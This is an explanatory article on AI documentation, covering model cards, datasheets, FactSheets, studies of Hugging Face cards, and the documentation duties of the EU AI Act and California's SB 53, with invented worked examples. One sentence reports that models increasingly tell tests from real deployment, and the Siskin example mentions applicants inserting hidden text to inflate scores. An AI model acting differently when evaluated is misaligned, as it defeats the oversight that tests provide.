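# AI documentation from model cards and system cards to legal requirements

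## What AI documentation is and who it is for

AI documentation is the written record of an AI model or product that its developer makes for people outside the development team. It typically covers the model's purpose, what went into it, how it performed in tests and where it fails. The best-known format is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Spitzer, Raji and colleagues, 2019) proposed these cards to discourage people from using models in unsuitable settings. Developers later began to publish longer reports, called system cards, which mostly cover safety tests and safeguards. For years all of this was voluntary, and each company chose what to write. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 have since made part of it compulsory.

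### Models and systems

A model is a trained program, so nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that the developer runs large amounts of data through a network of connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a finished model is essentially a very large file of them. Researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, so even someone who has the file cannot tell what the model will do by reading it, and has to test the model or rely on other people's tests.

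A system is the product built around a model. A chatbot, for example, adds a text box, standing instructions from the company, filters that block certain requests and perhaps a tool for searching the web. Under EU law, even an interface counts as a component that helps turn a model into a system. The European Commission applies this reasoning in its guidance on AI agents, explaining that an agent will typically count as a system with a general-purpose model inside it. The distinction matters for documentation because one model can be used in many systems. A clinic's appointment assistant and a recruiter's tool for sorting applications may run on the same model, and test results for the model alone give only a partial idea of how either product behaves.

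*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines the roles companies have along this chain. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, for money or for free. A company that builds another company's model into its own system is a downstream provider. The recruiter that uses the finished tool at work is a deployer.

Training data are the texts, images or other examples from which a model learns. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training. Developers and lawmakers count it in operations, or single steps of arithmetic on a chip. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to reach that figure.

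Compute is a convenient but rough measure for lawmakers. It is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins, but Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that California's threshold missed the models the Chinese company DeepSeek then offered, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

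An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It may consist of exam questions, a programming task or an attempt to make the model help with a cyberattack. Developers keep test data apart from training data, because a model that has already seen the answers will score better than it should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. It adds that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often. A score in a document therefore means little unless the reader also knows how the developer obtained it.

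### The information problem

A model's developer knows what data it collected, how much compute it used, which tests the model failed and which tests nobody ran. Buyers, the public and regulators know only what the developer tells them and what they can discover by using the product. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The average scores, cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, were 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. Economists have described the same problem in the used-car market, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" but the buyer does not. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies the comparison to AI and finds that people keep relying on AI systems with little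 information about their quality, despite European rules meant to help them.

Some of developers' reasons for withholding information are good. Describing a weakness may help an attacker, and describing the training method may help a competitor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges that disclosure can conflict with these interests but considers much of the conflict avoidable at present. Publishing what rivals already know does a company little harm. Developers can share commercially sensitive details with the government alone, provided it can keep them safe. They can also describe a risk in general terms while withholding a specific vulnerability until there has been time to fix it.

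Regulators also face a circular problem, described in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). They need facts such as training compute to establish that a law covers a developer, but they have no power to demand those facts until they have established that it does. The problem is worst for models that a company uses only internally, because there is no product launch from which regulators could learn that the models exist. SB 53 has no register of developers, but New York's comparable law partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to file a statement with a state office and renew it every two years.

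Documentation can narrow the gap, but the developer that writes it also gains most from a favourable account. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that ExxonMobil's own researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly treated such forecasts as speculative. The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but it concludes that outsiders must be able to verify what companies write. Even honest developers can document only what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of their own models.

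### The two laws

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products, to keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, have extra safety duties. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or credit decisions, must also keep technical documentation, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products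 that other safety laws already regulate.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. "Large" developers, whose annual revenue with affiliates exceeds $500 million, must publish a fuller report and a frontier AI framework, which sets out their rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A system card or model card that contains the required information satisfies the duty to publish a transparency report, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

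### Who reads the documents, and how they get them

Documentation has three main groups of readers: the public, downstream providers and authorities. The public includes journalists, academics, campaigners and ordinary users. They are often the first to notice harm, which is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would often prioritize open publication. However, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) observes that technical people largely produce these documents for other technical people, and that dense detail about a model can overwhelm everyone else.

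Downstream providers need to know what a model cannot do before they build on it. They also need this information to meet their own duties under the Act, as the European Commission notes in its answers on general-purpose models. The company that sells the recruiter's sorting tool, for example, will eventually have to document it as a high-risk system, which is hard to do well if the maker of the underlying model tells it nothing.

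Authorities read documentation when they buy AI products, design policy and enforce rules, and each task calls for somewhat different facts. A document that serves a buyer well may be of little help in a prosecution. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* warns that fixed documents do not necessarily contain what legal enforcement requires.

A document can reach these readers by publication or on request, or it can stay on file with the developer until someone has the right to see it. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* of the AI Act uses all three approaches for general-purpose models. The provider publishes a summary of training data and makes separate information available to downstream providers. It keeps the technical documentation on file, but must hand it over if asked by a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Whichever body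 receives it must treat it as confidential. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook through which providers can show that they comply, adds deadlines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists 14 days, in normal cases, for answering a downstream provider and at least ten years for keeping the file.

Developers send authorities some confidential documents without being asked. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter submit a Model Report to the AI Office before releasing a model with systemic risk. In California, large frontier developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. An earlier version of the bill, SB 53, would have made such assessments public,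 but legislators made them confidential to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets or security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a general shift towards private disclosure in both voluntary commitments and recent laws, and argues that private disclosure alone cannot create public trust. Private disclosure lets a company tell a regulator things that it could not safely publish, but it also prevents outside researchers from spotting mistakes.

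How a company releases and documents a model can determine who sees its training compute figure, and whether the figure is recorded at all. Suppose that a company trains a language model named Heron with 2 × 10^24 operations and offers it in Europe, and that the Commission does not class it as posing systemic risk. If the company includes the compute figure in a model card, the figure is public. If it sells access to Heron without publishing the figure, it must still include the figure in the technical documentation, which the AI Office can request but the public cannot. If it releases Heron under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, the Act exempts it from keeping that documentation. The company must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but the compute figure may go unrecorded, because neither the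 Act's documentation rule nor SB 53, whose threshold is fifty times Heron's compute, requires anyone to write it down.

If Heron had taken a hundred times as much compute to train, SB 53 would apply, and the company would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model. The law does not list training compute among the items for that report. A reader in California could infer from the report that training had probably taken more than 10^26 operations, but could not tell how many more.

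In their own formats, developers had been recording or leaving out training compute and many other items. The law may have kept each item, dropped it or changed who sees it, and may also have added items that the industry's formats lacked.

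## Model cards and datasheets, 2018 to 2021

Researchers proposed three of these formats in 2018. In March, a group mostly at Microsoft posted a draft on datasheets, which describe datasets. IBM researchers followed in August with FactSheets, which describe complete AI services, and a Google team proposed the model card in October. The model card spread most widely, after Hugging Face, a leading website for sharing AI models, adopted it.

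### The problem model cards addressed

In 2018, a company that picked up a publicly available model usually learned very little about how well it worked, what it was built for or where it failed. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, in their paper on model cards, pointed out that systematic errors came to light only after release, when the people they harmed complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the papers on datasheets and model cards, later tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women reached 33%, according to *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018). A buyer who saw only a program's overall accuracy would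 have had no reason to suspect this gap.

Other industries had made similar mistakes. Crash testers began using female dummies only after research on real accidents showed that women suffered serious head injuries in side impacts more often than men. Drug companies ran trials on men alone, and women later took doses that were too high for them. According to Spitzer and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration required trial results to be broken down by categories such as age, race and gender in 1998. The model card brings this practice to AI as disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for different groups or conditions instead of as one average.

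The paper also calls for results on combinations of groups, drawing its argument from a 1976 case in which Emma Degraffenreid and others sued General Motors for discriminating against Black women and lost. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, which left no jobs for Black women. Separate figures for women and for Black people would not have revealed the problem.

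### The nine parts of a model card

A model card should fill one or two pages. Spitzer and colleagues divided it into nine parts, which developers may adapt to their model. They also filled in a sample card for a program that detects whether a person in a photo is smiling.

Under *model details*, the developer identifies itself and gives the model's date, version, type and training methods, along with a citation, a contact address and a source of further information. The developer's name helps readers spot conflicts of interest, and the date helps them judge which data and techniques were available at the time. The version number lets them check whether a known bug affects their copy. Companies do not have to reveal proprietary training techniques here.

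*Intended use* covers the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it considers out of scope. The list of out-of-scope uses was based on warning labels on food and toys. The suitable uses on the smile detector's card are light-hearted apps, finding smiling photos and describing pictures to blind people. The card excludes emotion detection because the people who labelled the photos judged how a face looked, not what the person felt.

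*Factors* are conditions that may change how well the model performs. They include groups of people, the instruments that capture the input (such as a camera or microphone), and the surroundings (such as poor light). The developer lists the factors that probably matter and those it tested, and explains any difference. For the smile detector, the first list includes age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. The second has only age and gender, because the test photos came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures that lacked labels for the rest. Readers can see from the lists that the results don't cover skin type, although earlier research on face analysis had found large errors there.

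Under *metrics*, the developer states which performance measures it chose and why, and how it estimated their uncertainty. It also gives the decision threshold, which for a smile detector is the score above which it reports a smile. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real smiles. People can disagree about which error is worse. The operator of a surveillance system may care most about missing a suspect, whereas the people under surveillance may care most about false matches. The paper recommends that developers report every type of error and explain which ones they prioritized.

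Under *evaluation data*, the developer names the datasets used in the tests, explains why it chose them and describes any preparation, such as removing pictures without faces. Some of the datasets should be public so that other people can use them. The datasets should also include difficult cases. If a model will be used in a workplace where the staff are fairly similar, the paper suggests one test set that resembles the staff and a second with people who may be harder for the model, such as children and the elderly.

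*Training data* would ideally get the same treatment, but the paper makes an exception for data that are proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement. The developer then need only provide basic details, such as how the data are distributed across groups, and anything else that could point to likely biases. The second of the paper's two sample cards, for a program that scores how toxic an online comment is, uses this exception. Its entry for training data starts with the word "Proprietary", then defines "toxic" and mentions crowdworker-labelled comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. The entry has no breakdown by group, so it falls short of the paper's own minimum.

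*Quantitative analyses* contain the test results. The developer reports each metric for one factor at a time, then for combinations of factors, with error bars where possible.

Under *ethical considerations*, the developer describes any sensitive data in the model, any role the model may have in decisions about health or safety, the steps taken to reduce risk, and especially fraught uses. The developer should also try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how serious. If it can't determine this, it should note that it considered the question and doesn't know the answer. In the smile detector's card, this section has only two short sentences, which state that the faces belong to public figures and that the model infers no new information about them.

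*Caveats and recommendations* covers anything else, such as groups missing from the test data or recommended further tests. The smile detector's card notes that race and skin type are missing and that CelebA has only two gender categories. It adds that an ideal test set would also have labels for skin type, camera and lighting.

### What the average hides

The smile detector's card reports four kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the detector labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, all four rates were between 4% and 14%. The team estimated 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test results.

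Splitting the results by gender showed that the detector missed more of men's smiles than of women's. Splitting them by age as well showed a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for any other group, which means that the detector often reported older men as smiling when they were not. Spitzer and colleagues suggested training the detector further on pictures of older men, and thought it best suited to tasks such as finding fun moments in a photo collection.

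Such a problem can disappear in an average. To take invented figures in the same range, suppose the detector labels 1,000 photos as smiling.

| Group | "Smiling" labels | Wrong labels | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% |
| Women | 650 | 28 | 4.3% |
| Men | 350 | 29 | 8.3% |
| Younger people | 700 | 33 | 4.7% |
| Older people | 300 | 24 | 8.0% |
| Younger women | 450 | 18 | 4.0% |
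| Younger men | 250 | 15 | 6.0% |
| Older women | 200 | 10 | 5.0% |
| Older men | 100 | 14 | 14.0% |

Older men account for only a tenth of the labels, so errors in their labels have little effect on the overall error rate of 5.7%. Splitting the results by gender alone or by age alone gives error rates no higher than about 8%. Only a split by both shows that one in seven labels for older men is wrong.

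The choice of metric can also hide a difference between groups. A smile detector might miss 10% of smiles and raise a false alarm on 10% of unsmiling faces in every group. In a group of 100 people where 50 are smiling, it finds 45 of the smiles and adds five false alarms, so 10% of its "smiling" labels are wrong. In a group of 100 where only 20 are smiling, it finds 18 and adds eight false alarms, so 31% of those labels are wrong. A developer that reported only the rates of missed smiles and false alarms could truthfully describe the detector as equally accurate for both groups. The paper links these measures to competing mathematical definitions of fairness. For example, "equality of opportunity" requires equal false negative rates across groups, and "equality of odds" requires equal false positive rates as well.

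The card for the toxicity program compares two versions of the same model. The testers inserted identity terms into template sentences instead of using real comments, which contain a disproportionate amount of abuse aimed at certain groups and would distort the comparison. Version 1 did badly on sentences with the words "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", but version 5 did better after its developers had worked on the bias. The paper concludes that a developer should update the card with every release.

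### A card without a checker

The developer writes the card and chooses the groups, metrics and test data, and nobody outside the company has to approve any of it. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". The paper described it as unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardized enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not. It therefore recommended other checks alongside the card, such as third-party audits and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail.

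In *FactSheets*, IBM researchers Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) argued that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, because they may choose the ones that flatter their product. If common standards defined each metric precisely, customers could repeat the tests themselves and the industry could avoid compulsory third-party testing. But the paper reported that no such standards existed, even within a single field of application. Developers who adopted model cards in the following years had to choose metrics and test conditions on their own.

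### Datasheets for datasets

A model card covers the trained model and leaves most questions about the data to a separate document. In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with one too. Their questions fall into seven groups:

- **Motivation:** why the dataset exists, who created it, on whose behalf, and who paid.
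- **Composition:** what the items are and how many there are, whether they are a representative sample of something larger, and what errors or confidential or offensive material they contain. If the data concern people, the creators also describe the subgroups, any sensitive information and whether a reader could identify individuals.
- **Collection process:** how and when the creators obtained the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether anyone carried out an ethical review. For data about people, this part also covers whether they knew, whether they consented and whether they can withdraw.
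- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the creators changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- **Uses:** what people have already done with the dataset, what else it could serve for, and which tasks it is unsuitable for.
- **Distribution:** who will receive the dataset, when and how, and under which licence or other restrictions.
- **Maintenance:** who looks after the dataset, how users will hear about corrections, and what happens to old versions.

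Datasheets are meant equally for the people who use a dataset and the people who create it. Gebru and colleagues advised creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They opposed automating datasheets because creators would then skip the thinking that writing one is meant to prompt. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data are in the dataset may also find a datasheet useful.

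The team spent about a year revising the questions, partly by testing them with product teams at two large US technology companies. An early draft had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, which the product teams tended to avoid, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, for example about consent. Dataset creators could answer these without making a legal judgment, and the answers were still relevant to compliance. This made the datasheet easier for companies to accept, but it left readers to draw the legal conclusions themselves.

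A developer might learn from a datasheet that a photo collection contains few older men, but would need a model card to learn whether a model trained on that collection makes more mistakes with them. Neither document proves that its contents are accurate, and "Datasheets for Datasets" states explicitly that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains. Some datasheet questions are also hard to answer for data scraped from websites, since the dataset's creators often cannot ask the people concerned for consent or find out their age or ethnicity. This problem has become more important because developers of large language models rely heavily on text from the web.

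The EU AI Act's documentation list for high-risk systems later included the word "datasheets", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations keep any training dataset without a datasheet out of their registers. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) found that the original datasheet questions already covered some security-relevant information and that only a few more questions were necessary.

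### IBM's FactSheets

A FactSheet describes a finished AI service, which may contain several models. A speech translation service, for instance, may use one model to recognize the words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result. Arnold and colleagues argued that documenting each part was not enough, because a system built from safe components can still be unsafe, and careful design can make a system safe even when its components are not. They also intended FactSheets for a different reader, because the people who build a service are mostly data scientists, while its customers are mostly software developers, who may lack the expertise to judge a model from technical details.

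The format follows the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that its product meets a standard. Telecommunications and transport companies, among others, use such declarations. They are often voluntary, and the supplier usually does the testing itself. IBM's version has five groups of questions:

- **Statement of purpose:** the supplier, the service, its intended use and its past applications.
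- **Basic performance:** test data, methods and results, how an outsider could verify them, and whether any third party has tested the service.
- **Safety:** possible bias and other harms, consent, redress for people who suffer harm, whether the service can explain its outputs, and how it copes when real-world data drift away from the training data.
- **Security:** likely attacks and misuse, protection of user data, and plans for a breach.
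- **Lineage:** the training data, the training methods and the history of updates, in enough detail for a later audit.

A FactSheet covers more than a model card, which has no dedicated parts on security, redress or third-party tests. The supplier may add test results but may not remove old ones, and must issue a new version of the document whenever the service changes. However, the instructions accept "Proprietary" as an answer, so the supplier can withhold much of this information and still complete the form.

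The paper includes a sample FactSheet for an imaginary fingerprint-checking service, which shows how much a candid supplier could reveal. The supplier states that the service works less well for children and people with a history of manual labour, that people without fingerprints cannot use it, and that none of these groups has any means of redress. No third party has tested the service. On fairness, the supplier reports no systematic differences between groups, but it tested only its own employees and other office workers in the building. That test was unlikely to detect the problem with manual workers that the supplier mentions elsewhere. A regulator or customer who read only the fairness answer would be misled, although every statement in it may be true.

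### How developers filled in model cards

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used software that searched headings and text for keywords to identify which of the usual sections each card contained. This method detects whether a developer wrote something on a subject, but not whether it was accurate or useful.

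| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, and seldom how well it worked or where it failed. Spitzer and colleagues had nearly the reverse in mind, since they treated training data as the part a company might have to leave out. Hugging Face's openness explains some of the difference, because many of its users publish models for others to modify and have less reason than a company to hide their training methods.

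Disaggregated evaluation, the central idea of the 2019 paper, had largely disappeared in practice. Liang and colleagues observed that developers who reported test results tended to give a single figure for the whole test set. Only 8.1% of the sections on intended use mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses. Disclaimers were the most common theme in the limitations sections of the 100 most downloaded models. Examples included statements that a model was for demonstration only or that third parties were responsible for any risks. Such disclaimers protect the developer but do little to help users predict where the model will fail.

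*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), the journal version of the study, reports that only 20% of the top 100 cards contained every section that Hugging Face recommends. It also shows that the share of cards with a limitations section fell between 2020 and 2022. Developers may have become less willing to discuss weaknesses, as the researchers suspected, but an influx of individual developers could also have lowered the share without anyone changing their habits. Individuals wrote about limitations less often than organizations did, and the number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks.

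The section on environmental impact was one of the few that became more common, because of automation. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 contained standard text from tools that write part of a model's card while training it. This works well for measurements such as carbon emissions, which software records more reliably than a person would. It would work less well for limitations or unsuitable uses, because somebody has to think about how other people might use the model.

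Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card attracts users. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards took about 40 minutes each and averaged 597 words. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They then compared the change with that of a control group of 92 similar models that received no new cards, to separate the effect of the cards from any general change in traffic.

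The results differed between the two batches. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the control group, so the cards had no visible effect. The researchers suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday had reduced traffic in the weeks after the first upload. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second upload and should have affected the control group as well. The experiment included too few models to establish whether a better card brings a developer more users.

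Cards have since become much more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face had one, about 1.25 million cards in total, with a median length of 238 words. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reported that 993 of the top 1,000 models had a card. Popular models also have longer cards, with medians of 451 to 483 words in *Learning From the Best* (2026). But a model needs little documentation to be included in these counts, because Hugging Face displays a model's README file, the general introduction that accompanies most shared software, as its model card. The shortest card in the 2025 count was 11 characters long.

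### What is still missing

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with what AI ethics experts expect of them. They used 26 sets of guidelines and three documentation formats to list 43 items that a model's documentation should cover. The original model card format covers 20 of these items and FactSheets cover 24. The researchers then read ten real cards. Five from models that earlier studies had singled out for good documentation together covered 13 items. The other five, from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025, together covered 11.

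All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results, and nearly all stated the intended uses. None explained how a user could find out why the model had produced a particular output, although nearly all the guidelines call for this. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found some information on this subject in about 20% of a sample of 100 cards. None of the ten cards discussed user autonomy, such as how a person can override the model's output, or trade-offs between competing goals, such as accuracy and privacy. Several mentioned possible bias without describing how the developers had looked for it or what they had done about it. Only one card reported an audit.

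Ten cards are a small sample, and the 43 items partly reflect expectations that arose after 2019. The comparison also left out datasheets. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that none of the three formats asks where, how and when the developer obtained the training data, but Gebru and colleagues had designed the datasheet to record this. The original proposal was to publish a card and a datasheet together, so a developer who publishes only the card leaves that gap open. Most developers also left out results by group and the risks of harm, although the 2019 format asks for both. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers treat the card as marketing and use it to display what a model can do.

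Arnold and colleagues had expected customers and peer pressure to make voluntary documents a de facto requirement, much as happened with the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. It became normal for popular models on Hugging Face to have some kind of card. But Energy Star requires products to meet a threshold under common test methods. Model cards have no common test methods or threshold, and a developer can meet the expectation of having a card without reporting any test results.

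## The EU file for high-risk systems, 2021 to 2026

EU lawmakers based the AI Act's documentation requirement for high-risk systems on the technical file, a much older document than the model card. EU product-safety law has long required makers of machinery, medical devices and many other goods to compile this file before selling their products. Article 11 extends the duty to providers of high-risk AI systems, and Annex IV lists what their file must contain.

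### The technical file in product-safety law

The CE mark on a product is the manufacturer's own declaration that it meets EU rules. Before a company puts the mark on a circular saw, it has to work out how the saw could injure someone and how the design prevents this. It collects the drawings, calculations and test results that support its conclusions in a file, adds the instructions and signs a declaration of conformity. For most machines, nobody outside the company reads this file before the sale, but inspectors can demand it for at least ten years afterwards. Riskier products, such as pacemakers, also need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The file for a medical device also includes a plan for monitoring the device after sale.

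A model card helps people decide whether and how to use a model, while a technical file is evidence that a product meets specific legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the AI file must show that the system complies with the Act's rules for high-risk systems and must allow authorities and notified bodies to check this. Those rules cover risk management, data quality, event logs, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must complete the file before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date.

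This procedure suits AI systems less well than it suits saws. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) notes that a provider may need details of third-party data or models that the supplier considers confidential. Some risks also depend on where and how people use the system, so they may not appear until after release. A substantial modification calls for a new version of the file, but it is unclear which modifications are substantial.

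### The nine points of Annex IV

The Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It exempts some minor uses, such as purely preparatory tasks, but Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's copy of the rules, shows that these exemptions never apply to systems that profile people. Suppose a small company sells Siskin, an imaginary tool that compares CVs with a job advertisement and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Siskin would almost certainly need a file.

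The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine points. The *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, explains what to write under each. The guide came out of a pilot scheme with companies and is not binding. One of its examples is a system that helps employers decide whom to promote.

Point 1 is a general description of the system: its purpose, provider and version, the hardware and software it works with, the forms in which it is sold, its user interface and its instructions. Siskin's maker would write that the tool ranks applicants for office jobs, runs as an online service and receives CVs from the employer's recruitment software. Photographs are required only if the AI is part of a physical product. AESIA also expects details of the developers' qualifications, which Annex IV does not mention.

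Point 2, on how the provider built the system, is the longest and has eight items.

| Item | What the provider must describe | What Siskin's maker might write |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Development steps, including any third-party models or tools | We adapted another company's language model, using 400,000 past applications. |
| (b) | The system's logic, assumptions, goal, expected output and trade-offs | Siskin predicts whom a recruiter would invite to interview. It ignores names and photos, which makes it slightly less accurate. |
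| (c) | Architecture and computing resources | One component extracts text from the CV and another scores it. Training took 300 hours on eight chips. |
| (d) | Training methods and data, in "datasheets" | Twelve employers supplied the applications, two-thirds of them from men. Recruiters' past decisions served as labels. |
| (e) | The human oversight that the system needs | Recruiters must be able to see the reasons for a score and overrule it. |
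| (f) | Changes planned in advance | We retrain Siskin every six months and repeat all the tests before release. |
| (g) | Tests, test data, metrics and possible discrimination, with signed and dated reports | We tested Siskin on 20,000 applications that we had kept out of training. |
| (h) | Cybersecurity measures | Siskin deletes hidden text that applicants insert to raise their scores. |

Item (b) requires a company to write down choices that it might otherwise never have to defend. In AESIA's promotion example, the developers assumed that they could assess an employee's written appraisals by counting positive words such as "good" and "efficient". An inspector reading this could question whether it was a sensible way to choose managers. In the guide's other example, a system that awards public aid, the developers accepted more wrongful payments to reduce the risk of wrongly refusing a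 family, and they recorded the reason for this trade-off and its consequences.

In point 3, the provider describes how the system works in practice, including its capabilities and limits, its accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended results, sources of risk, human oversight and the input it needs. Siskin's maker might report that scores are less reliable for people with career breaks or foreign qualifications. AESIA also tells providers to state the lowest acceptable values for accuracy and robustness. Annex IV sets no minimum, so the provider decides what is good enough and has to persuade an authority if challenged.

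Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. Siskin's maker could justify measuring how many suitable applicants the tool rejects by explaining that recruiters rarely discover these mistakes, because they never meet the rejected applicants. Point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system. One risk for Siskin is that busy recruiters will accept its ranking without reading any CVs.

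Point 6 is a record of relevant changes during the system's life. In AESIA's promotion example, an insurer and a bank wanted faster results, so the developers rewrote parts of the software to run calculations in parallel. The change required new tests, and the developers prepared an update sheet listing the new software libraries, the interface changes and every section of the file they had revised.

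Under point 7, the provider lists the harmonised standards it applied. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that applies none must describe its own solutions in detail. AESIA noted in December 2025 that the standards for the Act were still unpublished, which left small companies with more to explain. Point 8 is a copy of the declaration of conformity. Point 9 is the plan for monitoring the system after sale, which for Siskin could include comparing different groups' scores every three months and investigating complaints.

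### Datasheets and accuracy by group

Item 2(d) of Annex IV shows the influence of the research formats most clearly. aai-institute's *Data documentation*, a guide for engineers, notes that the annex explicitly mentions datasheets. Much of the required content matches the 2018 datasheets proposal by Gebru and colleagues, though the Act does not refer to that proposal or define the word. A provider must describe the training data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data.

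Annex IV does not require other details from the research format, such as who funded a dataset, how much the labellers earned or who will maintain the data. Nor does it mention consent, although privacy law may require the company to document that elsewhere. It does require the datasheet to describe training methods, which researchers had assigned to the model card. The words "where relevant" give providers some discretion, but Siskin's maker could not sensibly use them to skip the datasheet, because the tool's behaviour depends on its training data.

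Point 3 of Annex IV includes disaggregated evaluation, the central idea of the model card, as "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons". This turns a practice that most developers on Hugging Face had neglected into a legal duty. But the annex doesn't specify the groups, require results for combinations of groups or mention error bars. It also uses the word "accuracy", which in statistics usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. Invented results for Siskin show the weakness of that measure.

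| Group | Suitable applicants | Suitable but rejected | Unsuitable but accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 300 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 1,000 women | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90% |

Siskin is equally accurate for men and women, yet it rejects one in six suitable men and four in five suitable women. A provider could report the two accuracy figures and claim to have satisfied point 3. Items 2(g) and 4 make this harder because they also require the provider to measure potentially discriminatory impacts and justify its choice of metrics. AESIA's suggested measures include the difference in "equal opportunity" between groups, which would show the gap between suitable men and suitable women.

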